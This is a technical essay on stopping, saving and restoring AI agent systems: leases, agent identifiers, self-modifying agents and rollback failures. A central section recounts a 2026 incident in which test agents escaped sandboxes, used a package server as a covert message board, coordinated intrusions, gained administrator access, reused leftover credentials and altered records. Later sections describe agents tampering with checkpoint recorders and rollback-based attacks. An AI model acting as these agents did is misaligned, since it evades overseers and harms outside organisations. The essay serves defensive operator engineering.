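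Scheduled jobs also break the rule that a process starts work only when it receives a message. A developer can fix this by counting each scheduled job as an unacknowledged message until someone deletes the job. An agent with a nightly job then correctly counts as unfinished, and the operator has to cancel the job before the algorithm can report that the system has finished.

The same process tree can be used to send a stop command. Each process passes the command to its children, waits for their acknowledgements and then replies to its parent, so a helper process missing from the tree never receives the command.

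### Why silence does not prove that a machine has stopped

If the operator orders the helper's server to stop and gets no answer, the operator cannot tell why. The server may have crashed, or it may have stopped as ordered but the network lost its reply. The network may also have lost the order, or the server may be too busy to have read the order yet.

Asking again helps only if the network recovers. Waiting longer makes it less likely that the reply is just slow, but silence proves the server has failed only if there is a known limit on how long messages and replies can take. If the network always delivered messages within one second each way and a working server always answered within another second, three seconds of silence would be proof. Ordinary networks have no such limit. A server that the operator can't reach may also still be connected to the payment service, because a fault often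 affects only one route.

An operator who owns the server can cut its power through a separate management connection, and a cloud customer can ask the cloud company to end a virtual machine. Either step gives much better evidence that a process has stopped than a lack of response does. But both erase the memory the operator wanted to save, and neither works on a machine the operator doesn't own or rent.

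### Leases

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent between computers. An agent built to use leases regularly asks a lease server for more time and shuts itself down if it gets no approval. The operator can therefore stop the agent without sending it an order, by refusing further renewals and waiting. The operator can also use the renewal requests to keep a current list of the programs that hold leases.

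The longest possible wait after the last renewal is

L + e + s

where L is the length of the lease, e is the largest error of the program's clock over that time, and s is how long the program needs to finish its current action and shut down. With a lease of 60 seconds, a clock error of 0.1 seconds and 5 seconds to shut down, the operator has to wait about 65 seconds.

The wait grows if agents grant leases to their own subagents. The main agent can renew the tester's lease just before its own expires, and the tester can do the same for the helper, which may then run for almost three minutes. To keep the original limit, no lease should end later than the lease of the agent that granted it.

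Shorter leases reduce the wait but cause more false stops, in which a healthy program shuts down because it could not renew in time. Suppose 1,000 programs hold 60-second leases and each tries to renew every 15 seconds. After a successful renewal, a program has three more attempts before its lease ends. If 1% of attempts fail at random, all three will fail about one time in a million, causing nearly six false stops a day across the 1,000 programs.

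In practice, failures tend to happen together. If the lease server is unreachable for more than 45 seconds, all 1,000 programs stop. Ten-minute leases would keep the programs running through that outage, but the operator would have to wait ten minutes to stop anything. A false stop may set a coding agent back a few minutes, but it can hold up a whole synchronous training job.

Freezing a machine can also make a program treat a lease as valid after it has expired, because some timers count only while the machine is running. If an operator freezes a virtual machine with 40 seconds left on a lease and resumes it the next day, the program inside may act on the expired lease for another 40 seconds. The program should therefore contact the lease server before its first action after a restore, and other services should reject requests made under an expired lease.

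A lease stops only programs that are built to check for one. The hourly check at the hosting company doesn't use a lease, so it would keep running. Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to the services a program uses. A key that expires after an hour stops working however the program is built, as long as the service checks the expiry time. Expiring keys would not stop the hourly check either, because it opens a public page that needs no key.

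### Identifiers for agents

All these searches would be easier if every agent carried an identifier that other services recorded. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed this, together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. To help find the parts of a system, the identifier should be unique to one running copy and name both the agent that started that copy and the person or company responsible. The harness should issue and sign the identifier so that an agent can't make one up. An operator could then ask each service for all requests from the main agent or its descendants.

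A restored copy needs a new identifier, which *Agent libOS* provides, or the logs will mix its actions with those of the original. A search by identifier will still miss programs that don't have one. A payment service could refuse requests from these programs, but a public website can't easily do so without also turning away ordinary visitors.

Current practice falls well short of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can recognise the product, but the website cannot tell from the signature which run or subagent sent the request. Inside companies, many agents may share one key, as they did in the test environment where OpenAI lost control of a large group of agents in July 2026.

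### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but the agents could all install software from the same internal package server, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

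OpenAI had several chances to notice this before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. Responders found that it came from test agents using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists both among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

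The package server failed late on 4 July because the agents used it heavily. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board through another channel on the rebuilt server.

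The shutdown dealt with the server but not the group of agents that had been using it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know that the message board existed or how important the communication was. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. The model may therefore have learned to look for both, and a new server could not remove anything stored in its weights.

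The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, but at first nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face.

Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a server that ran their containers, so much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems that day came after the alert.

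OpenAI connected the two incidents by comparing credentials. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an account the agents had been using to store files at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had records of only part of the activity, and OpenAI needed both sets to recognise its own agents.

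### What OpenAI had to stop

Responders had to do more than end the test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also replaced the servers they knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster with its database and storage. A full rebuild takes a lot of work, but it does not depend on finding every change the agents had made.

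The agents also left behind files, which a list of processes would not have included. In a separate test on 19 July, agents using a different model found access material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But another checkpoint from the same family was still running on OpenAI's own systems, where a search should be easiest. OpenAI did not shut it down until 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI describes it as a low-traffic checkpoint, which may explain the delay, because one that is seldom used leaves few log entries.

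### Reconstructing what the agents did

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

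OpenAI could stop the 1,200 agents without identifying them, because it could end all the tests. An operator in a hurry can stop more processes than necessary and work out which ones belong to the system later. Reconstructing the system requires knowing exactly which agents were involved. OpenAI found most of them by searching the agents' transcripts for the message board's location, which returned 1,196 transcripts.

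OpenAI had started the agents separately, but some gave tasks to others on the message board, so a list of launched agents would not have shown how they worked together. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of the 30 randomly chosen agents METR examined, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents had also chosen their own names. The investigators first took the coordinator's name for a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent.

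To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of a few percentage points, and the method can't find agents that never used the main message board. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, although the investigators believe this was a small share of the communication.

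The transcripts had gaps, partly because containers had restarted, and the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also altered some of the records. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. METR warns that the agents made mistakes and that the investigators probably missed some of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that its findings were misleading.

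Ninety percent of the activity is probably enough to explain what happened, since the main events appear in many transcripts and messages. But it would not be enough to restore the group as it was on 11 July, because the investigators did not know which messages were missing.

### What later searches found

OpenAI has since looked for other cases. According to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected this to take months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million.

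The search has turned up activity long after it happened. On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website about three months earlier, in June, and accessed non-public data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny reports that this was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice about such access, and that the Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of data.

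The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 and not yet tested in court, claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the cases. The complaint counts 27 publicly reported incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

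After the July incident, OpenAI began to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who may pause or end a run and who approves a restart. Clear authority matters because the run on 27 June continued even after responders had found the activity. But people also need time to act on that authority. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

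If that account is right, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such behaviour than at stopping it. A 60-second lease that the monitoring system could stop renewing would have ended the run within about a minute of detection, without waiting for a reviewer. It would also have ended every harmless run the monitor flagged, so the amount of legitimate work interrupted would depend on how often the monitor is wrong.

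## Saving a system that changes its own code, memory or weights

The methods described so far work only if the saved program can read the saved data, which may not be true for an agent that rewrites itself. If the agent replaces part of its program while an operator is copying it, the checkpoint can combine an old program with new data, two parts that never worked together.

### Four kinds of self-modification

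An agent can edit its notes or other long-term memory, write new tools or skills, rewrite its harness, or update its model's weights. A skill is a reusable instruction that the harness adds to the model's prompt when it is relevant to the task, such as a reminder to check that a file exists before reading it.

| What changes | What the operator has to save together | What can go wrong if the parts come from different moments |
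|---|---|---|
| Notes and long-term memory | The notes, their search index and the code that reads them | Searches miss new notes or return deleted ones |
| Tools and skills | The tool's code, the packages it needs and the instructions for using it | The model calls a tool with options the tool no longer has |
| The harness | The program on disk and in memory, its settings, its data and the name of the model | The program misreads the data |
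| Weights | The weights, the optimizer state, recent training examples and the model version behind each example | Training pushes the weights in the wrong direction |

Changes to the harness are easy to miss because a running program can differ from its file. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions Gödel Agent, which changes itself by monkey patching, meaning that it replaces functions in the running program's memory but not in its file. An operator who saves only the file loses these changes, but can keep them by copying the process's memory with a tool such as CRIU.

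Some agents change in several ways at once. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose behaviour depends on its weights and a library of skills. After failures, a language model writes new skills, which take effect immediately. Training adjusts the weights later, when the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. Suppose the agent fails because it did not check a file path, and gains a skill that prevents this. Training on the failed attempt would penalise the model for a mistake that the skill has already corrected. The system therefore labels each attempt with the generation number of the skill library and deletes outdated attempts before training.

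A partial restore can make these stamps misleading. If an operator restores the skills from generation 7 but keeps training data from generation 8, the next library the agent writes will also be number 8 but contain different skills, so the old data will appear current.

### When code and memory come from different moments

Suppose the coding agent from the tax example keeps a file of spending limits. One entry reads "tax tables: 40", which the harness treats as dollars. The operator saves the memory at 14:05:00 and the code at 14:05:40. Between the two saves, the agent switches to cents to avoid rounding errors, so it rewrites the function that reads the file and changes the entry to 4000. The checkpoint holds the old entry and the new function.

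| Restored code | Restored entry | Limit the agent applies |
|---|---|---|
| Old (dollars) | 40 | $40 |
| New (cents) | 4000 | $40 |
| New (cents) | 40 | $0.40 |
| Old (dollars) | 4000 | $4,000 |

With the checkpoint in the example, the restored agent refuses the purchase. If the operator had saved the code first and the memory second, the agent could have spent a hundred times too much. Neither mistake causes an error message, because 40 and 4000 are both valid amounts. A hash check would also pass, because every file matches what the operator saved.

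*Agent libOS* changed the meaning of an empty list of allowed effects in its permission records. In the first version, an empty list meant no restriction, but in the second it forbids all effects on outside services. The software therefore keeps the original meaning when it converts old records. Without that step, an unrestricted agent would lose all access, and old code reading a new record would treat a complete ban as no restriction.

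A version number in each file prevents the code from silently misreading it, provided the code rejects versions it does not support, but it does not repair the checkpoint. It is better to save the code and the memory in one step, for example by taking a single snapshot of a file system that holds both. If they are stored in different places, the operator can note the versions of both before and after copying, and repeat the copy if either has changed. *A Calculus of Consistent Component-based Software Updates* (2010) includes a similar check for replacing parts of a running program. The check compares the state at the start of the update with the state at the end, and starts a recovery procedure if they are inconsistent. If an agent changes faster than the operator can copy it, every copy fails such a check, just as repeated copying never catches up with a program that changes its memory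 too quickly. The operator then has to freeze the agent.

### Whole versions or a log of changes

An operator can keep many versions of an agent by storing each one whole, or by storing one full version and a log of the changes since. Whole versions do not depend on one another, so damage to one leaves the rest usable. A log shows what changed and when, and takes less space if the changes are small, but restoring from it takes longer, and one lost entry can make all later entries useless.

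The space saved by logging changes to the weights depends on how training changes them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on user interactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. That could mean 1,750 versions a year. If each took up 800 GB, the size of Llama 3.1 405B's compact weights, they would fill 1,400 TB. Cursor's training adjusts all the weights, so a log of the changes could be nearly as large as the weights themselves and might save little space.

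Many systems train only a low-rank adapter, known as LoRA. It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower tables:

W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines small updates with occasional full versions. The method works on models in a 4-bit format, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values within its block. A range of exact values rounds to the same stored value, and the method changes each weight only within that range. Each update is a separate file, and removing it restores the released model bit for bit. The room for changes gradually runs out, and the operator then has to round the updated weights again and issue a new full version.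 In the tests, this rounding changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the stored values and lowered average benchmark scores by 0.8 points. The operator also has to record which full version each update belongs to, because an update made for the old version doesn't fit the new one.

Replaying a log also requires the interpreter that was in force at each entry, meaning the code that gave the entry its effect. Suppose the log in the tax example holds commands that raise a spending limit from zero:

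1. "Add 40." The harness counts in dollars, so the limit becomes $40.
2. The agent replaces the harness with one that counts in cents.
3. "Add 500." The limit rises by $5 to $45.

If the operator replays both "Add" commands, the limit becomes $540 with the old harness but $5.40 with the new one. Each entry therefore has to name the code version that ran it, and the operator has to keep every version with the packages it needs.

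If a system logs results, such as "the limit is now $45", it can be restored without running the old code again. For MetaClaw, this log would have to include the text of each skill, just as a harness's log has to include the model's replies.

### Carrying old state over to new code

After an upgrade, operators usually want to keep the new code and make the old state work with it. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) defines this conversion as a function that maps the old program's internal state and current step to a state and step of the new program. The function leaves out the outside world and past input and output, because the update cannot change them.

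Converting saved data to a new format loses information if the new format has no place for an old value, such as the name of the person who approved each payment. A conversion can also merge different values, as when rounding to whole dollars turns both $40.20 and $40.45 into $40. If the new code needs something the old code never recorded, such as an expiry date for each approval, the conversion has to insert a guess.

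The new code may also lack a matching step from which the agent can continue, for example if the agent is halfway through a payment routine that the new code divides differently. Converting between turns avoids most such cases because no routine is running then.

Agents cause similar losses when they condense their own memory. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can omit the exact identifier or date a later action needs and still score well in recall tests. For example, an agent that records only that it paid for a tax table cannot look up the payment by its number. Ding and colleagues describe rollback as the rarest capability in managing agents' state.

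Agent libOS requires an operator to convert its own database step by step from versions 4 to 6 up to version 7, and it rejects anything older. This prevents the new software from silently misinterpreting data older than version 4, but someone who has such data may need the old software to read it.

### What Agent libOS saves

Agents in *Agent libOS* can write tools and skills while they work, so a checkpoint has to include these along with the agents.

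| Included in a checkpoint | Left out |
|---|---|
| The agent, its subagents, their memory and their messages | Background tasks that are still running |
| Tools and skills, including code the agent wrote | The progress records of the supervisor for long tasks |
| Actions the model has requested but not yet carried out | The list of outside services |
| Permissions at the time of the checkpoint | The state of those services |

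The database normally lists the objects in an agent's memory but doesn't store their contents, so a restart would lose them. A checkpoint can also save the contents needed to rebuild the agents. The list of outside services always comes from the current configuration, so a restored tool may fail if a service has changed since the checkpoint.

An operator can use a checkpoint to restore the original agent or to start a second copy, called a fork. A fork discards the pending actions so that they don't happen twice. Agent libOS also removes permissions with a limited number of uses from the fork. Otherwise, if the company had approved a single $40 payment before the checkpoint, the original and the fork could each pay it.

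It also limits the remaining permissions to what the original agent is allowed now, which excludes any that the company has since withdrawn. The fork's budget counts against its current parent's, so copying an agent does not create a new allowance.

In a test with 33 scripted tasks, the full system carried out 119 actions, all of them authorised. With the permission check for forks switched off, one of 120 actions was unauthorised. The check can therefore matter, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would.

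Agent libOS also restricts automatic resumption of a long task in which an agent has changed its own tools. It can resume automatically only if the agent activated a skill and did nothing else in that turn. After any other change to tools, skills or services, it flags the task for an operator and never repeats the action by itself. This is sensible because the same request might now run different code.

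### Archives of self-improving agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of versions. Each round has four steps:

1. The archive software picks a parent version, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new version.
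3. The software tests the new version on programming tasks.
4. It adds the version to the archive if the program compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise, it discards the version.

One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 20% to 50%. The archive stores the code changes between versions, along with the prompts and settings. It does not include the model's weights, because the agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing it. The best version solved 33% of the tasks when run with OpenAI's o3-mini instead, and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An archived program therefore behaves as it originally did only if the same model is still available.

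*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Some versions developed a lasting memory and a way to track how earlier versions performed. An archive of such agents has to keep these records with the code, because the procedure that makes the next version uses them.

### Weights that change during use

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model while people are using it. In the experiment, one GPU answered requests while another trained an adapter, which the system loaded into the running server after updating it. The system keeps recent conversations in a replay buffer to train on each one several times. With the best training method, the rate at which the model followed its rules under attack rose from 27% to 75%.

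The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 20 scenarios to test the model at each stage. Running one of these stages requires only the adapter and the base model. Continuing the training exactly also requires the optimizer state, the replay buffer and the version of the model that produced each conversation. The training formula uses that version to weight each token by the ratio

probability under the current version / probability under the version that produced it

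If the old version gave a token a probability of 20% and the current version gives it 30%, the ratio of current to old is 1.5. If the version number is missing and the software assumes the current version wrote the text, it uses a ratio of 1.

Training on conversations from much older versions of the model can be unstable. With one training method, results improved as the researchers raised the limit on a conversation's age to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Such a limit can fail if an operator restores the weights without restoring the buffer of stored conversations. Suppose the operator restores the weights and the update counter from update 100 but keeps the buffer from update 140. The software calculates the age of the newest conversations as 100 − 140, or −40 updates. With a limit of 25, it will keep them until update 165, although they come from a version of the model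 that no longer exists.

Other methods create more state to save. One method in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) trains the model to match a "self-teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the model's weights over time. The operator has to save the teacher's weights too, because the average can't be recomputed from the model's latest weights alone.

A good time to save a checkpoint is when new weights reach the server. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends them only at fixed boundaries. But its programs for judging answers and training the model run independently, so they may still be processing earlier conversations then. The operator has to either save that unfinished work too or wait for it to finish.

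### Copies that have diverged

Training during use can turn copies of one model into different models. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a method that gives each task its own adapter and, by default, updates it every five steps. Ten agents that start with the same weights on ten servers can then end up with ten different sets. The operator has to find every copy and save each adapter with its own conversation.

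An operator may later want to merge the copies into one agent. Software can merge their notes by comparing each copy with the last common version and combining the changes that do not overlap. But if one copy raised a spending limit to $60 and the other lowered it to $20, someone has to decide which limit applies. Code can conflict even when the changes are in different files. One copy may rename a function while the other adds a call to the old name, so the files merge without an error but the program fails.

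Weights are harder to merge because they have no separate entries for separate lessons. Even averaging two adapters can fail. An adapter stores two tables, B and A, and adds their product to the weights. If each table were a single number, one copy could have B = 2 and A = 3, and the other B = −2 and A = −3. Both adapters add 6 to the weight, so the copies behave identically. But averaging B and A separately gives 0 × 0 = 0, which erases what both copies had learned.

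Averaging the products gives the correct result of 6 in this example. But when copies have learned different things, a model with their averaged weights may do neither copy's job well. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can combine its learners because it does so regularly during training, before they diverge much. For agents that have worked separately for weeks, keeping each copy as a separate version is safer. The operator can also train one copy on examples from both, but this produces a new model that needs testing.

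### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own code can also damage the code that saves it. If the function that writes checkpoints is part of the harness, the agent might remove a field from the checkpoint format while tidying up the code. Every later checkpoint would lack that field, and the operator may not notice until a restore fails. The agent might also delete old checkpoints to free disk space or alter them deliberately. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents altered some of the records that investigators later needed.

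The recorder should run outside the sandbox, under an account the agent cannot use, and write to storage where existing files cannot be changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive and its method for choosing parents outside the code that its agents can rewrite. The main experiments in *Hyperagents* also kept the method for choosing parents fixed, but a preliminary test let agents change it. Agent libOS cannot protect its records from anyone with direct access to its database, so an agent that gained administrator rights could alter them.

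Even with a complete and unaltered archive, the operator has to decide which version was sound, and test scores are an uncertain guide. If a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine solves half of a set of 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so two versions that score 5 points apart may be equally good. A lower score also does not prove that a change was harmful, because the line of versions that led to the best agent included two drops in score. These tests measured only coding ability, and the researchers warn that repeated self-modification could strengthen unwanted behaviour that a benchmark does not measure.

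Cursor tests each new version of its model before release, but training can still introduce faults gradually. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. When a change is this gradual, it isn't obvious which version was the last good one.

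If a fault appears suddenly and remains in all later versions, the operator can find its origin by testing the middle version and repeating the search in the half that contains the change. For 1,750 versions, this takes at most 11 tests. But the search works only if the test reliably detects the fault. Ding and colleagues note that false or malicious information in an agent's memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Versions saved in between may pass every test even though they already contain that information.

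An operator who finds the harmful entry in a log of notes may be able to remove it and keep the later entries that do not depend on it. This is usually impossible with weights, because each later update started from weights that the harmful update had changed. The operator has to restore a version from before the harmful update, then either repeat the later training without the harmful data or lose what the model has learned since.

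## What a restore cannot undo in the outside world

Rolling an agent back restores only the state that the checkpoint covers. It does not undo payments or emails the agent sent after the checkpoint. The restored agent has no memory of these actions and may repeat them.

This problem is much older than AI agents. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't undo printing a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state it sent the output from, whatever fails later. They call this the output-commit problem. The usual solution is to save the state, or a log from which the system can rebuild it, before sending the output.

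A restored agent that follows this rule still has a record of its decision to pay, but that record does not show whether the payment went through.

### Paying first or recording first

In the tax example, the company has approved one payment of $40. The payment service has to make the payment, and the harness has to record that it is complete. These steps happen in two separate systems, so the harness's server can fail between them.

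| Order | State after a failure between the steps | What the restored agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | The money has gone, but the purchase still appears unpaid | Pays another $40 |
| Record, then pay | The purchase appears paid, but no money has gone | Never pays, and waits for a table that nobody will send |

More frequent checkpoints shorten the gap but can't close it. The harness could write two log entries, "about to pay" before the payment and "paid" after it. If the log then holds only the first entry, the operator can see that something went wrong, but can't tell from the log whether the server failed just before the request left or just after the payment went through. Only the payment service has that information.

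In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting first and recording first, on 96 small workflows: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. They caused a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows, and recording first went wrong in 93. The researchers placed every failure at the worst moment, so these results don't measure how often such failures happen by chance.

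An attacker can cause such a failure deliberately. In the study's double payment with LangGraph, the attacker controlled the server that supplied the receipt and caused the failure by having it return an error after the payment had gone through.

### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

*Safe to Resume?*, a preprint from August 2026, describes five such failures. They follow from its model of the recovery boundary, in which a restore combines parts from different moments. Even if each part is correct, the combination may be one that no uninterrupted run could have produced. In other cases the combination is possible but permits a step that an uninterrupted run would not, such as a second payment under one approval.

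| Failure | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | A checkpoint records that a deployment file passed its check, but does not include the file. After a crash, the software rebuilds the file from a template, and the agent deploys a version that nobody checked. |
| Inconsistent internal state | The saved parts come from different moments | The restored conversation records passing tests, but the restored files date from before the security fix. The agent submits the unfixed code. |
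| Changed outside world | Something the agent relied on is no longer true | The agent restores a list of recipients and sends confidential documents to someone who has since left the company. |
| Divergent replay | The agent repeats an unpredictable step and gets a different result | A random selection of tests finds a fault, but a crash destroys the result. The next selection misses the fault, and the agent releases the product. |
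| Unrecorded external effect | The restore removes the only record of an action | The agent creates an access key and crashes before noting its identifier. After the restore it creates a second key, and the first stays valid without anyone tracking it. |

Larger and better coordinated checkpoints can prevent the first two failures but not the other three, which involve the outside world or steps the agent takes after the checkpoint. Someone who can trigger rollbacks can also exploit divergent replay by repeating a random decision until they get the result they want.

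The first failure can also defeat a security check. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves project files before it edits them. In another of the study's attacks, Hermes removed malicious code from a project, scanned the clean version and recorded that it had passed. Instructions written by the attacker then caused an error and advised the user to roll back the files. The rollback restored the malicious code but left the passing result in the agent's state, so Hermes released the project as safe.

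### How often the failures occurred

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues used 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers shell commands, databases and a simulated household. They ran all 347 tasks on each of five products, for 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. The table shows the share of runs in which each failure occurred.

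| | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Unrecorded external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

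E2B's snapshots hold a sandbox's files and memory from the same moment, which explains why neither internal failure occurred, but they did not prevent the other three. Hermes and Cline handle files and conversation separately. Hermes returns the files to the chosen checkpoint but rolls the conversation back by only one turn. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both, so its 72% probably depends partly on which option people choose. According to the researchers, CrewAI had 0% for a changed outside world because its checkpoints dated from the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside.

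The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is of little use for judging agents that make payments or send emails. Most of the tasks changed only local files, databases or the simulated household, so a restored agent had almost no actions outside the boundary to repeat. An operator can make a better estimate by counting how many of an agent's actions reach other companies.

Not every difference counted in the 67.7% figure for divergent replay does harm. The researchers repeated the steps three times and counted any difference that affected something that could change the outcome of the task.

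A pipeline of AI agents did most of the analysis. One collected the record of each run, a second reconstructed which steps depended on which data, a third looked for possible failures, and a fourth restored the checkpoint to confirm them. The researchers then checked every case by hand. Of the failures the pipeline reported, 98.7% were real, and it found 99.9% of the real ones. It was weakest on unrecorded external effects, where it missed one in ten. The researchers also turned 30 of the confirmed failures into attacks, and all 30 worked. These results are good evidence that the pipeline applied its rules correctly, although the same team wrote the rules and did the checking.

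### Why a bank may accept the same payment twice

Many payment services reject accidental duplicates by comparing reference numbers. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) showed that this protection often fails after a restore. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number and makes the transfer. It then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and a faulty reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to its state before the transfer.

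The model now writes the request again, but with a new reference number, because its output can vary between runs. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number and sends another $500. The bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. With only ten runs, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 70%. The mechanism is convincing even with a small sample, because a new random number will almost never match one that the checkpoint does not contain.

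The researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. None of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

### Clocks, connections and credentials

A restored agent can misread its own notes because time has passed. If it wrote "the table costs $40 now" on Monday and an operator restores it on Thursday, it may read "now" as Thursday. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in the saved states of their test runs, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". They recommend recording exact values instead. If the agent writes "$40 at 14:05 on Monday, offer ends Tuesday", the harness can check whether the offer still applies.

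Closed connections are easier to deal with. The restored program has to reconnect, and the software libraries of Amazon Web Services (AWS) usually do this automatically, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*. An error at this point is inconvenient but visible.

A restore can do more harm if the outside session is still open and has changed since the saved point. In the third attack in *Safe to Resume?*, Cline was testing a mail-forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox was active in the session. Cline later switched to a real mailbox to read from it, and a service controlled by the attacker then caused an error. The user rolled back Cline's task history but not the session, so the real mailbox was still active. When Cline repeated the forwarding command, the mail service applied it to the real mailbox.

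An expired credential is usually harmless, because the service rejects it and the agent has to request a new one. A credential that the agent has already used is more dangerous. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee whose agent obtains a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the point just after it received the approval, then tells it to delete another customer's data. A service that checks only whether the approval's signature is valid accepts it again, as happened in both of the researchers' attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

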